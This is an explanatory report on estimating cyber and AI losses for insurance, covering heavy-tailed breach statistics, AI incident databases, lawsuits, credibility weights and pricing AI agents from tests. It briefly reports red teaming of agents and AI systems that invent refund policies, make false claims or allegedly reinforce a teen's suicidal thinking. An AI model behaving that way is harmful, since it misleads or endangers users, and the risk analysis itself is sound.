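The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto. If every loss is at least $100,000, then:

P(X > x) = ($100,000 / x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index, which equals 1/ξ in the generalised Pareto. A lower α means a heavier tail. The mean is $100,000 × α / (α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

| Tail index | Median loss | Mean loss | Insurer's mean payment with a $10 million limit |
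|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $141,000 | $200,000 | $199,000 |
| 1.1 | $188,000 | $1.1 million | $469,000 |
| 1.01 | $199,000 | $10.1 million | $550,000 |
| 1 | $200,000 | Infinite | $561,000 |
| 0.7 | $269,000 | Infinite | $1.09 million |

Lowering the tail index from 1.1 to 1.01 multiplies the mean loss by nine but barely changes the median loss. Someone who has seen only ordinary incidents couldn't tell which tail index was correct.

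A company can only lose a finite amount, but an infinite mean in the model is a sign that the average of past losses won't settle down, however long the record gets, because an occasional new loss will be big enough to pull it up. The variance is infinite for any tail index of 2 or less, so the formula for Var(S) fails for unlimited losses in every row of the table.

A policy limit solves this problem for the insurer, whose average payment is always finite, but not for the policyholder. With a tail index of 1.1 and a $10 million limit, only one loss in 158 exceeds the limit, but the amounts above it make up 57% of the mean loss, and the policyholder bears all of them.

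Most insurers have too few large losses to estimate the tail index precisely. With the standard method, Hill's estimator, the standard error is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of losses in the tail. For an estimate of 1.1 from a hundred large losses, the 95% range is about 0.9 to 1.3. The mean loss is about $0.4 million if the index is 1.3 and infinite if it is 0.9.

### How heavy the tail of cyber losses is

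Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data, mostly in the United States, from 2000 to November 2008. They measured each event by the number of identities exposed. Above about 70,000 identities, the sizes followed a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1, and the index was much the same for companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions. With an index that low, doubling the length of the record multiplies the total number of stolen identities by about 2.7, even if breaches are no more frequent.

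Edwards and colleagues tested more than 20 distributions on 2,253 US breaches from 2005 to September 2015, collected by the nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, and rejected all but the lognormal. A lognormal sounds milder than Maillart and Sornette's Pareto tail, but Edwards and colleagues say the two tails are indistinguishable.

That is true only within the range of the data. Suppose both models start from the same number of malicious breaches above 70,000 records, taken from Edwards and colleagues' fit. Over three years, each gives a chance of between a fifth and a quarter that some breach will expose at least 80 million records. For a breach of 3 billion records, the lognormal gives about 0.3% and the Pareto about 2%. Yahoo announced in 2017 that a 2013 attack had exposed all 3 billion of its accounts, which is only weak evidence for the Pareto because it is a single event.

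Maillart and Sornette's tail index is for records rather than dollars. Edwards and colleagues quote a cost model by Jay Jacobs in which the cost of a breach rises with the number of records to the power 0.76, so a breach of ten times as many records costs a little under six times as much. Dividing the tail index by 0.76 gives an index for dollar losses of about 0.92. With Maillart and Sornette's margin of error, the range is about 0.8 to 1.05, so it is unclear whether the average breach has a finite cost.

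In *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023) used larger databases and concluded that the mean and variance are infinite in most cases. They also found that the tail was getting heavier for malicious events but not for accidents.

### What an incident costs

Estimates of the typical cost range from five figures to seven.

Romanosky (2016) examined more than 12,000 incidents from 2004 to 2015 that the data company Advisen had compiled from public sources. He estimated that a typical incident cost the firm about 0.4% of its annual revenue. Woods and colleagues report that the 921 incidents with known costs had a median of $250,000, a mean of $7.84 million and a maximum of $750 million.

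Insurance Journal (2016) contrasted Romanosky's low estimate with the $3.5 million average from a Ponemon Institute survey, but this compares a typical cost with a mean. Romanosky's own mean, which covers other incidents as well as data breaches, is more than twice Ponemon's.

Woods and colleagues summarise a 2019 study in which Eling and Wirfs drew 1,579 cyber incidents from SAS OpRisk Global, a database of losses from operational failures. The median loss was $1.53 million and the mean was $43.49 million. These figures are so high partly because the database excludes losses below $100,000 and partly because big companies are more likely to report.

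The most recent claims study is Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), which covers 69,683 US cyber insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Among claims with a recorded loss, 50% cost more than $83,000, 10% cost more than $920,000, and 2.5% cost more than $5 million. Verizon withholds the mean to stop it circulating on social media, but says it is a seven-figure sum.

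Those numbers can be used to test the lognormal. A lognormal curve drawn through the $83,000 median and the $920,000 mark would put the top 2.5% of claims above about $3.3 million and the mean a little below $500,000. Both figures are well below what Verizon found. Mixing companies of different sizes may explain some of the gap, since the median was $38,000 for businesses with under $25 million in revenue and $283,000 for those with over $250 million. But Eling and Wirfs found that a lognormal would overestimate actual cyber losses, by a factor of between 2 and 12.

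Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) gives a far higher typical cost. It uses a later version of the Advisen database and reports that the median loss rose from $190,000 in 2008 to almost $3 million in 2024, compared with Verizon's 2024 median of about $110,000.

| Source | Losses studied | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky | 921 publicly known costs | $250,000 | $7.84 million |
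| Eling and Wirfs | 1,579 operational losses over $100,000 | $1.53 million | $43.49 million |
| Eling and colleagues | 2,476 malicious incidents in Advisen | $150,000 | $17.83 million |
| Cyentia Institute | Public incidents, 2024 | Almost $3 million | Not given here |
| Verizon | US insurance claims, 2019–2025 | $83,000 | Seven figures |

A retailer that wants a figure for its own risk analysis should probably start from the claims data for companies of its size. The public incidents are a better guide to how large losses can get.

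### Reading losses out of insurers' prices

Woods and colleagues tried to estimate cyber losses from insurance prices instead of incident data. They collected 6,828 prices from 26 cyber rate schedules that insurers filed in California between 2008 and 2018. The extra amount an insurer charges for a higher limit reflects what it expects to pay on losses that exceed the lower one. The researchers assumed that each price equalled the insurer's expected payout, then used a computer search to find the loss distribution that most closely reproduced the prices.

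The gamma distribution, which has a lighter tail than the Pareto, fit best for 16 of the 26 schedules. For a retailer with $50 million in revenue, averaging the best fit for each schedule gave a 2.3% annual chance of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million, and an expected annual loss of $428,000.

The 2.3% figure is useful because most of the insurers sold cover for losses in at least part of that range. The $428,000 figure is not useful because, according to Woods and colleagues, 54% of it comes from extrapolating a single insurer's schedule to losses of between $1 billion and $10 billion. That insurer's highest limit was $5 million, and a retailer with $50 million in revenue would go bankrupt long before it lost $1 billion.

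### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree on the most basic question, whether incidents are becoming more common. Maillart and Sornette found rapid growth until July 2006 and a plateau afterwards. Edwards and colleagues found no trend in either the number or the size of breaches from 2005 to 2015. Romanosky, who studied nearly the same years, said in NetDiligence's *Data Breach Costs* (2015) that incidents were increasing. Cyentia Institute estimates that a typical firm's annual chance of an incident rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024.

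Slow reporting explains some of this. In the Advisen data, Eling and colleagues found an average of 182 days between an incident and its first notice, and another 836 days before it entered the database. The most recent years therefore always seem to have fewer incidents. The researchers reconstructed the database as it stood in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021. Each version showed incidents falling at the end, and the later versions filled in the earlier dips. After correcting for the delay, the researchers found that malicious incidents had grown exponentially for two decades.

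Heavy tails can also make random variation look like a trend. Edwards and colleagues discuss a security company's report that the number of exposed records had jumped by 493% in a year, or 282% after a correction to one large breach. They simulated breaches with no underlying trend, and a jump of 282% still appeared in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons.

The dispute about costs is harder to resolve. Eling and colleagues found no significant change in the severity of losses, while Cyentia Institute, using a successor to the same database, found a fifteenfold rise in the median. Cyentia's figures run three years later, and the two teams processed the data differently, but a gap that large suggests that the choice of incidents explains much of it. Verizon's claims data fall in between, with the median rising by 80% from 2019 to 2024, against general inflation of about 23%.

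*SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of studies that measure harm from cyber incidents, concludes that the growth in breaches is contested and that neither typical nor extreme cyber losses are exceptional. Stock markets have also reacted less severely to incidents over time. According to WIFO's *Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021), a summary of Böhme's presentation of the work at an Austrian research institute, omitted variables and sampling biases cast doubt on many results.

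Omitting a variable from a loss model can make security look harmful. Large companies spend more on security and also attract more attacks, so an analyst who ignores company size will find that the companies with the most security have the most incidents. An insurer that based its prices on that pattern would charge higher premiums to customers with more security.

### What the records leave out

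Many incidents never become public. Edwards and colleagues cite surveys of security professionals suggesting that between 60% and 89% go unreported, though they note that the surveys were informal and can't be checked. Disclosure laws cover only some incidents. US hospitals, for example, had to report breaches of more than 500 medical records, so public data omit smaller breaches and make hospitals look unusually prone to them. Without knowing how many incidents are missing, an analyst can't turn a count of public breaches into a reliable frequency.

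Data on costs are even scarcer. Of the 111,253 incidents that Eling and colleagues took from Advisen, only 5,789, or about one in twenty, had a known financial loss after cleaning. These are unlikely to be a random sample, because a cost usually becomes public when a company has to tell its shareholders or somebody sues, and both are more likely after an expensive incident.

Surveys collect costs directly, but a few answers can dominate the result. If one of 600 companies reports a loss of $600 million, it raises the average by $1 million, even if the figure is wrong. The Ponemon Institute limits this problem by leaving out extreme breaches. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), it studied 600 organisations whose breaches ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records. This gives a stable average for medium-sized breaches. But nearly half of the malicious breaches in Edwards and colleagues'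 model are smaller than the smallest in the survey, and the survey includes very little of Maillart and Sornette's heavy tail, which begins at around 70,000 records. IBM (2026) drew on 602 organisations.

Claims records are more reliable because insurers have paid or set aside money for the losses, but Verizon notes that they omit some losses. An insurer doesn't record losses beyond the policy limit and often doesn't record damage to reputation. Some policies set lower limits for particular costs, such as extortion payments. Large companies also stack policies from several insurers, so no single claim shows the whole loss. Verizon therefore calls its figures a floor.

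That description is more accurate for the tail than for the median. Verizon left out claims on which the insurer paid nothing, usually because the loss was smaller than the deductible. Including those small losses would have lowered the median.

### The ransomware surge

In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment to unlock them. These attacks increased rapidly from about 2019, which makes 2020 and 2021 a good test of how well earlier claims predicted later ones.

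They predicted badly. The usual measure is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes on claims and the legal costs of handling them. Fitch, a credit rating agency, calculated that standalone cyber policies in the United States had an average loss ratio of 42% from 2015 to 2019. In 2020 it was 73%. An actuary who projected the five-year average forward would have expected $42 of losses for every $100 of premium, but actual losses would have been 74% higher. If expenses took another $30, the insurer would have lost $3 instead of making the expected $28 profit.

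Total losses equal the number of claims multiplied by their average cost, so moderate rises in both can produce a large rise in the total. A 30% rise in the number of claims and a 34% rise in their average cost together increase total losses by about 74%.

A deeper problem was that the old claims came from policies that mostly covered data breaches, whose cost depends on how many records a company holds. A factory may hold few customer records and still lose a lot of money if ransomware stops its production line, so a model based on records would rate it as a low risk. In the filings that Woods and colleagues collected, the latest from December 2018, insurers charged an average of $843 for ransomware cover, compared with $7,211 for basic cyber liability. Business interruption cover was separate and would have paid for some of the damage, but ransomware was plainly not insurers' main worry.

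Competition made matters worse. Woods and colleagues found that one insurer had cut its prices by more than 40% over nine years and another had cut its prices sharply in 2018. Around the same time, John Elbl of the catastrophe modelling firm AIR complained in *Modelling cyber risk* that many underwriters were "not doing any underwriting at all" and simply quoted a price for each limit. So the surge happened partly because insurers predicted losses poorly and partly because they didn't use the predictions they had, and the loss ratio alone can't separate these two causes.

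*Know your cyber blind spots* (2021), from the actuarial consultancy Milliman, went beyond this episode and criticised frequency-severity models in general for assuming "that the past will repeat itself". This fairly describes how people use the models, but the collective risk model doesn't require last year's frequency. An actuary who had noticed the rise in ransomware could have put a higher frequency into the same formula, although choosing it would have taken the kind of judgement FAIR analysts use.

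### How far the market has recovered

Insurers could correct their mistake quickly because most cyber policies last a year. Marsh, an insurance broker, reported that US customers renewing in the last quarter of 2021 paid 130% more on average than a year earlier. In the last quarter of 2022, renewal prices rose another 28%. Insurers also demanded better security, such as a second login step for remote access. *Behind the Firewall* (2025), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, describes two other common responses to changing losses: lowering the caps on particular kinds of cost, and making customers bear a larger share of each loss.

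Profits recovered within two years. Fitch reported that the loss ratio on standalone policies fell to about 65% in 2021 and 43% in 2022, almost exactly its level before the surge. The ratio fell because insurers charged more for the risk and accepted less of it, not because incidents became cheaper. Verizon found that the median claim cost more in 2024 than in 2019.

Prices began to fall in 2023 as insurers competed for business again, but only by single-digit percentages a year. At the end of 2024, a customer whose premium had followed Marsh's averages would still have been paying more than twice the 2020 price. The market is profitable but still small. The reinsurer Munich Re estimated worldwide cyber premiums at about $15 billion in 2024, and Eling and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers less than a tenth of cyber losses. They attribute the low coverage partly to heavy tails,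 which make insurers reluctant to offer high limits, and partly to slow reporting, which leads companies to underestimate their own risk.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, doubt that insurers can rely on the same process of loss and correction for AI agents. They note that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would grow 64-fold in the two years cyber insurers took to bring their loss ratio back down. Longer tasks don't necessarily mean larger losses, but by the time an insurer had collected and analysed two years of claims, its customers would be using agents for very different work.

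## Assembling a loss record for AI from incidents and lawsuits

An insurer with no AI claims of its own can start from other people's records. Journalists, volunteers and courts have documented AI failures for about a decade, and several groups have organised these records into datasets. An actuary would want a count of loss events, the cost of each, and a measure of how much AI was in use at the time. The datasets provide a rough count of events but very few costs, and they don't measure AI use.

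### What each record counts

Many researchers start from the AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026) describes in TIME as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. Its incident numbers had almost reached 1,700 by autumn 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the editors added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. They had added 101 from August to October 2025.

The entries vary a lot. In AI Incident Database entry 1697, a Californian police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. That is a real harm, but it came from the officer's misuse, and nothing in the entry's title suggests that the system malfunctioned.

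According to Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025), staff at the MIT AI Incident Tracker categorise incidents from a crowdsourced database using a taxonomy developed at MIT. They also rate each incident's severity and note whether a person or an AI system caused the harm. An analyst can use those labels, but adding the tracker's total to the database's would count the same events twice.

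The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, automatically groups news articles and lists about 16,400 incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could have led to harm but didn't. Some entries cover more than one event. For example, OECD's *AI-Driven Insurance Claim Denials Lead to Harm and Lawsuits in the US* (2026) covers an industry-wide practice that wrongly denied the claims of an unknown number of patients and homeowners.

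Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged these two collections with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. They removed reports in which no harm had occurred, combined duplicates, and treated an event and any later lawsuits about it as one incident. That left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, two thirds of them found only in the OECD monitor.

Lawsuits are easier to count, though the totals still depend on how an AI lawsuit is defined. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, working with MIT and the insurance firm Testudo, found more than 700 US suits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Trout and colleagues started with 415 entries in a George Washington University database, removed four duplicates, and found 173 suits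 over generative or frontier AI filed from 2023 to 2025. They also cite a press count of about 800 AI suits by US consumers in 2025 alone.

The growth rates are closer than the totals. Gallagher Re reports that filings rose 137% from 2024 to 2025, and the press count rose 140%.

| Record | What one entry is | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A reported or alleged harm involving AI | Nearly 1,700 by autumn 2026 |
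| MIT tracker | An incident from a crowdsourced database, with added labels | No separate events |
| OECD monitor | A group of news articles about a harm or hazard | About 16,400 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | A harmful event or episode, including later lawsuits | 9,001 |
| Gallagher Re, MIT and Testudo | A US lawsuit over generative AI | Over 700 |
| Trout and colleagues | A lawsuit over generative or frontier AI, filed 2023–2025 | 173 |

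*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a smaller study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Companies that use AI without building it, such as the retailer with the refund agent, barely appear in that data. The retailer could still be liable for what its agent does. Gallagher Re found that courts and regulators generally hold the company using an AI system responsible for its outputs. The retailer's losses may be missing from the data because they are small, recent or private.

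### Who reports, and when

Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to securities filings. Most of the others are reported only when someone outside the company notices them and a journalist takes an interest. Journalists are more likely to cover a deepfake of a footballer than a wrongly refused refund. Trout and colleagues add that AI agents often appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results, so even the company may not know about a failure.

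The dates are unreliable too. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database added four Croatian deepfake incidents with consecutive numbers, although one dated from 2023 and the others from August to October 2024. An analyst who counted by entry number would see a burst of Croatian fraud in 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues used the date the harm began where they could, but for 865 of the 1,901 incidents they matched to filings, they had only the date under which a database listed the incident.

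Duplicates can also inflate incident counts. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) traces three cases of lawyers filing briefs with invented citations, and those cases account for five records across the two main databases.

The AI harms that reach court differ from those that journalists report. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares federal court opinions with recorded incidents. Discrimination and unequal performance make up 14.9% of the incidents, while the nearest category makes up 4.7% of the opinions. System failures and limitations account for 26.4% of the incidents and have no clear counterpart in the opinions. Litigation trackers also differ. Copyright accounts for only 11.2% of the suits in Gallagher Re's data, slightly behind patents, but it dominates in J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026).

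### Deciding whether AI caused a loss

The OECD monitor and insurers' claims files err in opposite directions. In one OECD entry, an automated label classes a major service outage as an AI incident on the grounds that an AI malfunction contributed to the harm, even though the same label includes the company's denial that AI caused the failure.

Insurers are more likely to miss AI's role. Allianz Commercial (2026) is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, including accidents blamed on faulty vehicle safety systems and suits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. It expects such cases to cost the industry around $100 million. Yet AI wouldn't rank among the top 20 causes of loss in current claims data, partly because claims handlers file AI losses under cyber, product liability or directors' liability. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz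 Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that most insurers aren't set up to track AI losses.

Allianz concludes that confirmed losses are only a small part of the total. Some losses are certainly hidden because they are misfiled, but that doesn't show how many there are. Allianz also has a commercial reason to suspect a large number, because it sells insurance to businesses that worry about such losses.

If a supplier's AI model gives a retailer's customers bad advice, the developer, the firm that installed the model and the retailer may blame one another. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* describes such disputes spreading the losses from one AI failure across several kinds of insurance policy. An actuary who checks claims under only one kind will find only part of the cost.

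### Missing costs and the $1.5 billion settlement

No cost figure can be found for most incidents. Trout and colleagues say that public incident data lack the detail needed for pricing, and they want a shared database with estimated losses, the model involved, root causes and technical logs. Lawsuits are of limited help because many end in private settlements and others take years. An analyst should leave unknown costs blank, since entering zero would record every confidential settlement as having no cost.

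Secrecy also makes the publicly known costs unrepresentative. US courts must approve class-action settlements, so the largest group settlements are public, but a company can usually settle privately with a single family or customer.

The best-known public figure is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay authors over pirated books. Suppose it was one of 700 lawsuits and the other 699 cost $1 million each:

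(699 × $1 million + $1,500 million) / 700 = $3.1 million

One case, a settlement of about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, triples the average loss and makes up 68% of the total. The median is still $1 million. The average also depends on what counts as an event. Counting each book as a separate loss event lowers the average in the same record to about $4,400.

If an actuary capped each loss at $10 million and modelled the excess separately, the average here would be $1.01 million, but the model of the excess would be based on a single case.

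The retailer has a better reason to leave the settlement out. The lawsuit concerned how Anthropic had obtained books, and the retailer doesn't collect books to train models. The case also provides no evidence about how often a refund agent makes mistakes. An insurer covering model developers should include the settlement, although its own claims records might not show the full amount. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) notes that Anthropic is reportedly paying some of it from its own funds.

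### From incidents to a rate

People are using AI much more, so incidents can increase even if AI isn't becoming more dangerous. An analyst therefore needs the number of incidents per unit of use, just as road safety researchers count deaths per mile driven. No one counts AI use as precisely as miles driven, so the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, built one index for incidents and another for use, with a method that Trout and colleagues describe.

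The incident index averages four series:

- generative and frontier AI incidents in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's disclosures, which cover complaints and moderation in the EU and reports to a US child-protection body
- Anthropic's disclosures of banned accounts and child-protection reports
- lawsuits from the George Washington University database

The usage index combines Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on access to models. Spending counts twice, to offset the emphasis on consumers. AIUC set each series to 1 in 2023 and averaged them. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26:

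3.77 / 19.26 = 0.196

Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years.

AIUC then recalculated the ratio, leaving out one series at a time. The 2025 ratio ranged from 11% to 31% of its 2023 level. When AIUC left out two series at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 versions. The exception relied entirely on company disclosures, which are mostly missing for 2023.

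This shows that no single series produces the decline, but it can't show that the series measure the right thing. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the incident index mixes actual harms with allegations and with misuse that companies prevented, and that three annual figures are too few to establish a trend statistically. They also suspect that the press increasingly ignores routine AI failures, which would make the rate appear to fall even if nothing had improved. Companies' growing investment in detection has the opposite effect, because it uncovers more abuse.

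From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. That is much less than the average fall of 56% a year that the combined index implies. Better detection could explain some of the gap, as could the difference between misuse that a company catches and harm that newspapers report. It seems safe to say that use grew faster than recorded incidents, but the 80% figure is much less certain.

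The retailer can't use the index to set a loss event frequency, because the index shows a relative change and gives no starting rate. The retailer also shouldn't divide its own error rate by five, because banned accounts and deepfakes have little to do with whether an agent invents a refund policy. Even if the 80% figure were exactly right, a company whose use had grown as fast as the index would have had 3.77 times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2023.

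### Larger losses

Trout and colleagues also argue that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour one passenger's discount. In 2025 the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google, alleging that false claims in Google's AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful death suits against AI companies, which Trout and colleagues think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

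These are chosen examples, and a growing record will tend to contain larger losses anyway. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.1, multiplying the number of incidents by 3.77 makes the largest one about 3.3 times as big:

3.77^(1/1.1) = 3.3

The jump from a discounted airfare to tens of millions of dollars is far bigger than that, and it probably reflects a change in what people use AI for. Customer service chatbots seldom have long personal conversations with teenagers, so an actuary should treat general-purpose chatbots as a separate exposure rather than assume the retailer's agent now carries the same risk.

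The wrongful death suits are also hard to enter as losses because the AI's part in the death is still only alleged. The AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page includes the death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, whose parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking. An insurer facing such a suit would record a reserve, which is its estimate of what it will eventually pay, and revise it as the case proceeded. Public datasets contain no reserves, so a pending suit raises the loss count without adding to the total cost.

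The two trends could cancel out. If incidents per unit of use fell to 0.196 of their earlier level, the average loss would have to be 5.1 times as large to keep the expected loss per unit of use unchanged. Nobody has enough recorded costs to tell whether the average loss has risen by more or less than that.

### How much weight to give fifty claims

Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 companies that use AI agents and receives 50 claims in a year, a frequency of 2.5%. Its cyber policies have a claim frequency of 5%. Actuaries use credibility theory to decide how far to trust a small record like this and how far to fall back on another estimate:

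estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × other estimate

Z is the credibility weight, between 0 and 1. In the traditional approach, an actuary first decides how many claims would deserve full weight. A common standard is that the observed frequency should be within 5% of the truth with 90% probability. If claims follow a Poisson distribution with mean n, their standard deviation is √n, and 90% of outcomes fall within about 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. So:

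1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n

n = (1.645 / 0.05)² = 1,082

With 50 claims, the 90% margin is 23% instead of 5%. The actuary shrinks the weight until random variation in the record moves the final estimate by no more than the permitted 5%:

Z = √(50 / 1,082) = 0.21

The insurer's estimate is then 0.21 × 2.5% + 0.79 × 5%, or about 4.5%. Even after a full year of evidence, the cyber figure still gets 79% of the weight.

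That is reasonable if cyber claims are a good guide to AI claims. A later method, Bühlmann credibility, takes account of how uncertain the other estimate is. If m is the number of claims that estimate predicts and c is its standard deviation as a share of its mean, then for Poisson claims:

Z = m / (m + 1/c²)

The cyber figure predicts 100 claims. If its standard deviation is half its mean, Z is 100 / (100 + 4), or 0.96, and the insurer's estimate drops to 2.6%. The same 50 claims therefore receive a weight of 0.21 if the actuary considers how noisy the record is, or 0.96 if the actuary considers how trustworthy the cyber figure is. The Bühlmann answer seems more sensible for a new technology, but it still requires choosing a value for c.

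Both calculations cover only frequency. To estimate total losses to the same standard, the traditional method multiplies the required number of claims by 1 plus the squared ratio of the standard deviation of claim costs to their mean. With an average claim of $200,000 and a standard deviation of $1 million, the ratio is 5 and the multiplier is 26, so the insurer needs 1,082 × 26, or about 28,000 claims. Its 50 claims would get a weight of 0.04. If the variance is infinite, as it may well be for cyber losses, no number of claims is enough.

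### When the system changes within months

At 50 claims a year, the insurer would need almost 22 years to collect 1,082 claims. Credibility theory assumes that the underlying risk stays the same throughout that period, but Trout and colleagues expect AI loss data to lose its value in months.

Suppose the customers replace their models every six months and the insurer discards claims from the old ones. It will never have more than about 25 relevant claims, and the traditional weight falls to 0.15. To collect 1,082 claims within six months at the same frequency, it would need about 87,000 customers. Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) draws on claims from more than 110,000 cyber policyholders, but they don't all run AI agents, let alone similar ones. Late reporting adds to the problem. Eling and colleagues found an average delay of 182 days between a cyber incident and its first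 notice, which would use up the entire six months.

Some failures persist when the model changes, so discarding every old claim is too strict. Two of the three cases of invented citations involved lawyers who had used ChatGPT, and the third involved other AI tools. An actuary could reasonably keep old claims for a persistent problem like this one and drop those caused by a flaw that a developer has fixed. This requires knowing the cause of each claim, which is the detail most often missing from current records.

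Insurers could also pool their claims. Ten insurers with 25 recent claims each would have 250, enough for a weight of 0.48. Trout and colleagues think sharing should be easier than it was in cyber insurance, because figures such as hallucination rates don't help attackers or identify customers, and the data soon go out of date, so insurers have little reason to keep them private. But a coding agent and a refund agent fail in different ways, so a larger pool may be less relevant. Claims with a common cause also provide less information than independent ones. If each faulty update typically produces ten claims at once, the insurers need about 10,800 claims to match the accuracy of 1,082 independent claims.

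## Pricing insurance for AI systems without claims history

Even a larger pool of claims wouldn't give the retailer's insurer a reliable price this year. Trout and colleagues therefore propose testing the agent and using the results where an actuary would normally use claims. Trout's employer, AIUC, sells AI insurance and would gain if the idea caught on. The other contributors include insurers, brokers, academics and staff of AI developers, though they don't necessarily endorse every statement.

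### Test results in place of claims

The calculation is the familiar one, but each number comes from a new source:

expected annual loss = severity × probability × usage

Insurers can estimate severity, the cost of a failure, largely from similar losses that didn't involve AI. A chatbot that leaks a customer's records exposes its owner to much the same claims as an employee who leaks them. Insurers can also learn how bad a failure could get from red teaming, in which testers try to break the system. They can estimate the probability of failure from performance evaluations, which involve running the system on realistic tasks and counting its mistakes. They can measure usage by tracking, for example, the number of requests sent to the model, much as some motor insurers collect driving data from a customer's vans.

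Suppose an insurer runs the retailer's agent through 20,000 simulated refund conversations, and the agent invents a refund policy in 10 of them. This rate of one in 2,000 matches the assumption in the FAIR analysis, so with the same 400,000 conversations a year and the same costs, the expected loss is again $3,000 a year.

Ten failures is a small sample, so the 95% range for the true failure rate runs from about half the observed rate to nearly double it. The expected loss could therefore be from $1,400 to $5,500, which is still precise enough to set a price.

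The insurer then multiplies by factors for the system's design, the customer's industry and the chance that one failure hits many policyholders at once, and divides by one minus its profit margin. With invented factors of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.5 and a 30% margin, the premium would be:

$3,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 1.5 / 0.7 = $4,629

Choosing those factors takes judgement. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear insurers, who have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and cyber insurers, who take up to 25% off for excellent security. They also describe a "rule of two", which says an agent should do at most two of three risky things: read untrusted input, access private data, and communicate externally or make significant changes. The retailer's agent does all three, since it reads customers' messages, looks up their records and issues refunds.

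An insurer must avoid counting a safeguard twice. If the agent's output filter was running during the 20,000 test conversations, the measured failure rate already includes the filter's benefit, and a further discount for the filter would make the premium too low.

Metering, or pricing by usage, is probably the easiest improvement to defend. Insurers often use revenue to estimate exposure, but a retailer that expands its agent from a pilot of 20,000 conversations to 400,000 has 20 times the expected loss on roughly the same revenue.

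### Failures too rare to test for

Testing works less well for the retailer's more expensive problem, the leak of customer records. If the agent leaks nothing in n test conversations, the 95% upper limit on its leak rate is about 3/n. After 20,000 conversations without a leak, that limit is 0.015%, or 60 leaks a year at the retailer's volume. To show that the rate is no higher than the retailer's own estimate of about one leak every two years, the agent would have to complete some 2.4 million test conversations without a leak.

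Red teamers can find leaks faster because they look for them. If 31 of their 500 attacks succeed, the insurer has a decent estimate, about 6%, of the chance that an attack succeeds, which is called susceptibility in FAIR. But the insurer still has to guess how many outsiders will attack the agent in a year, and whether they will be as skilled as the testers.

Trout and colleagues also argue that a system has a "meaningfully truncated" tail if it won't leak sensitive data under sustained attack. That seems too strong, because failed attacks show only that these testers didn't find a way in. A firm limit on permissions is better evidence. An agent that can't retrieve more than 100 records in a day can't leak a million overnight, whatever prompts it receives.

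Test results go out of date as models and attacks change, so some standards for AI agents require new technical evaluations every quarter.

### Pricing one task at a time

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, go further and price each task an agent performs. Their raw material is the trace, a log of the agent's actions. They score each action mainly by how hard it is to undo, so that reading a file scores zero, a completed payment scores 0.9 and a permanent deletion scores 1. They combine these scores with the customer's assets and the policy terms:

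expected claim = probability of a loss × share attributable to the agent × share the insurer bears × average cost above the deductible, up to the limit

The premium adds a charge for bad outcomes, based on the average of the worst 5% of losses.

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a coding agent repairs some software and then updates a live database. Eight of its ten actions can't cause a loss. Updating the database without a rehearsal raises the estimated chance of a loss from 6% to 23%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324. Few customers would pay that to insure one task. They would do better to have somebody review the update first, since Xu and colleagues assume that a review costs a software company $80.

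They report three main results, which rest on different mixtures of real and invented data.

| Result | Real data | Simulated or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Average pricing error falls from $17,700 to $569 | Published failure rates and loss amounts, used for calibration | Customers, tasks, traces and losses |
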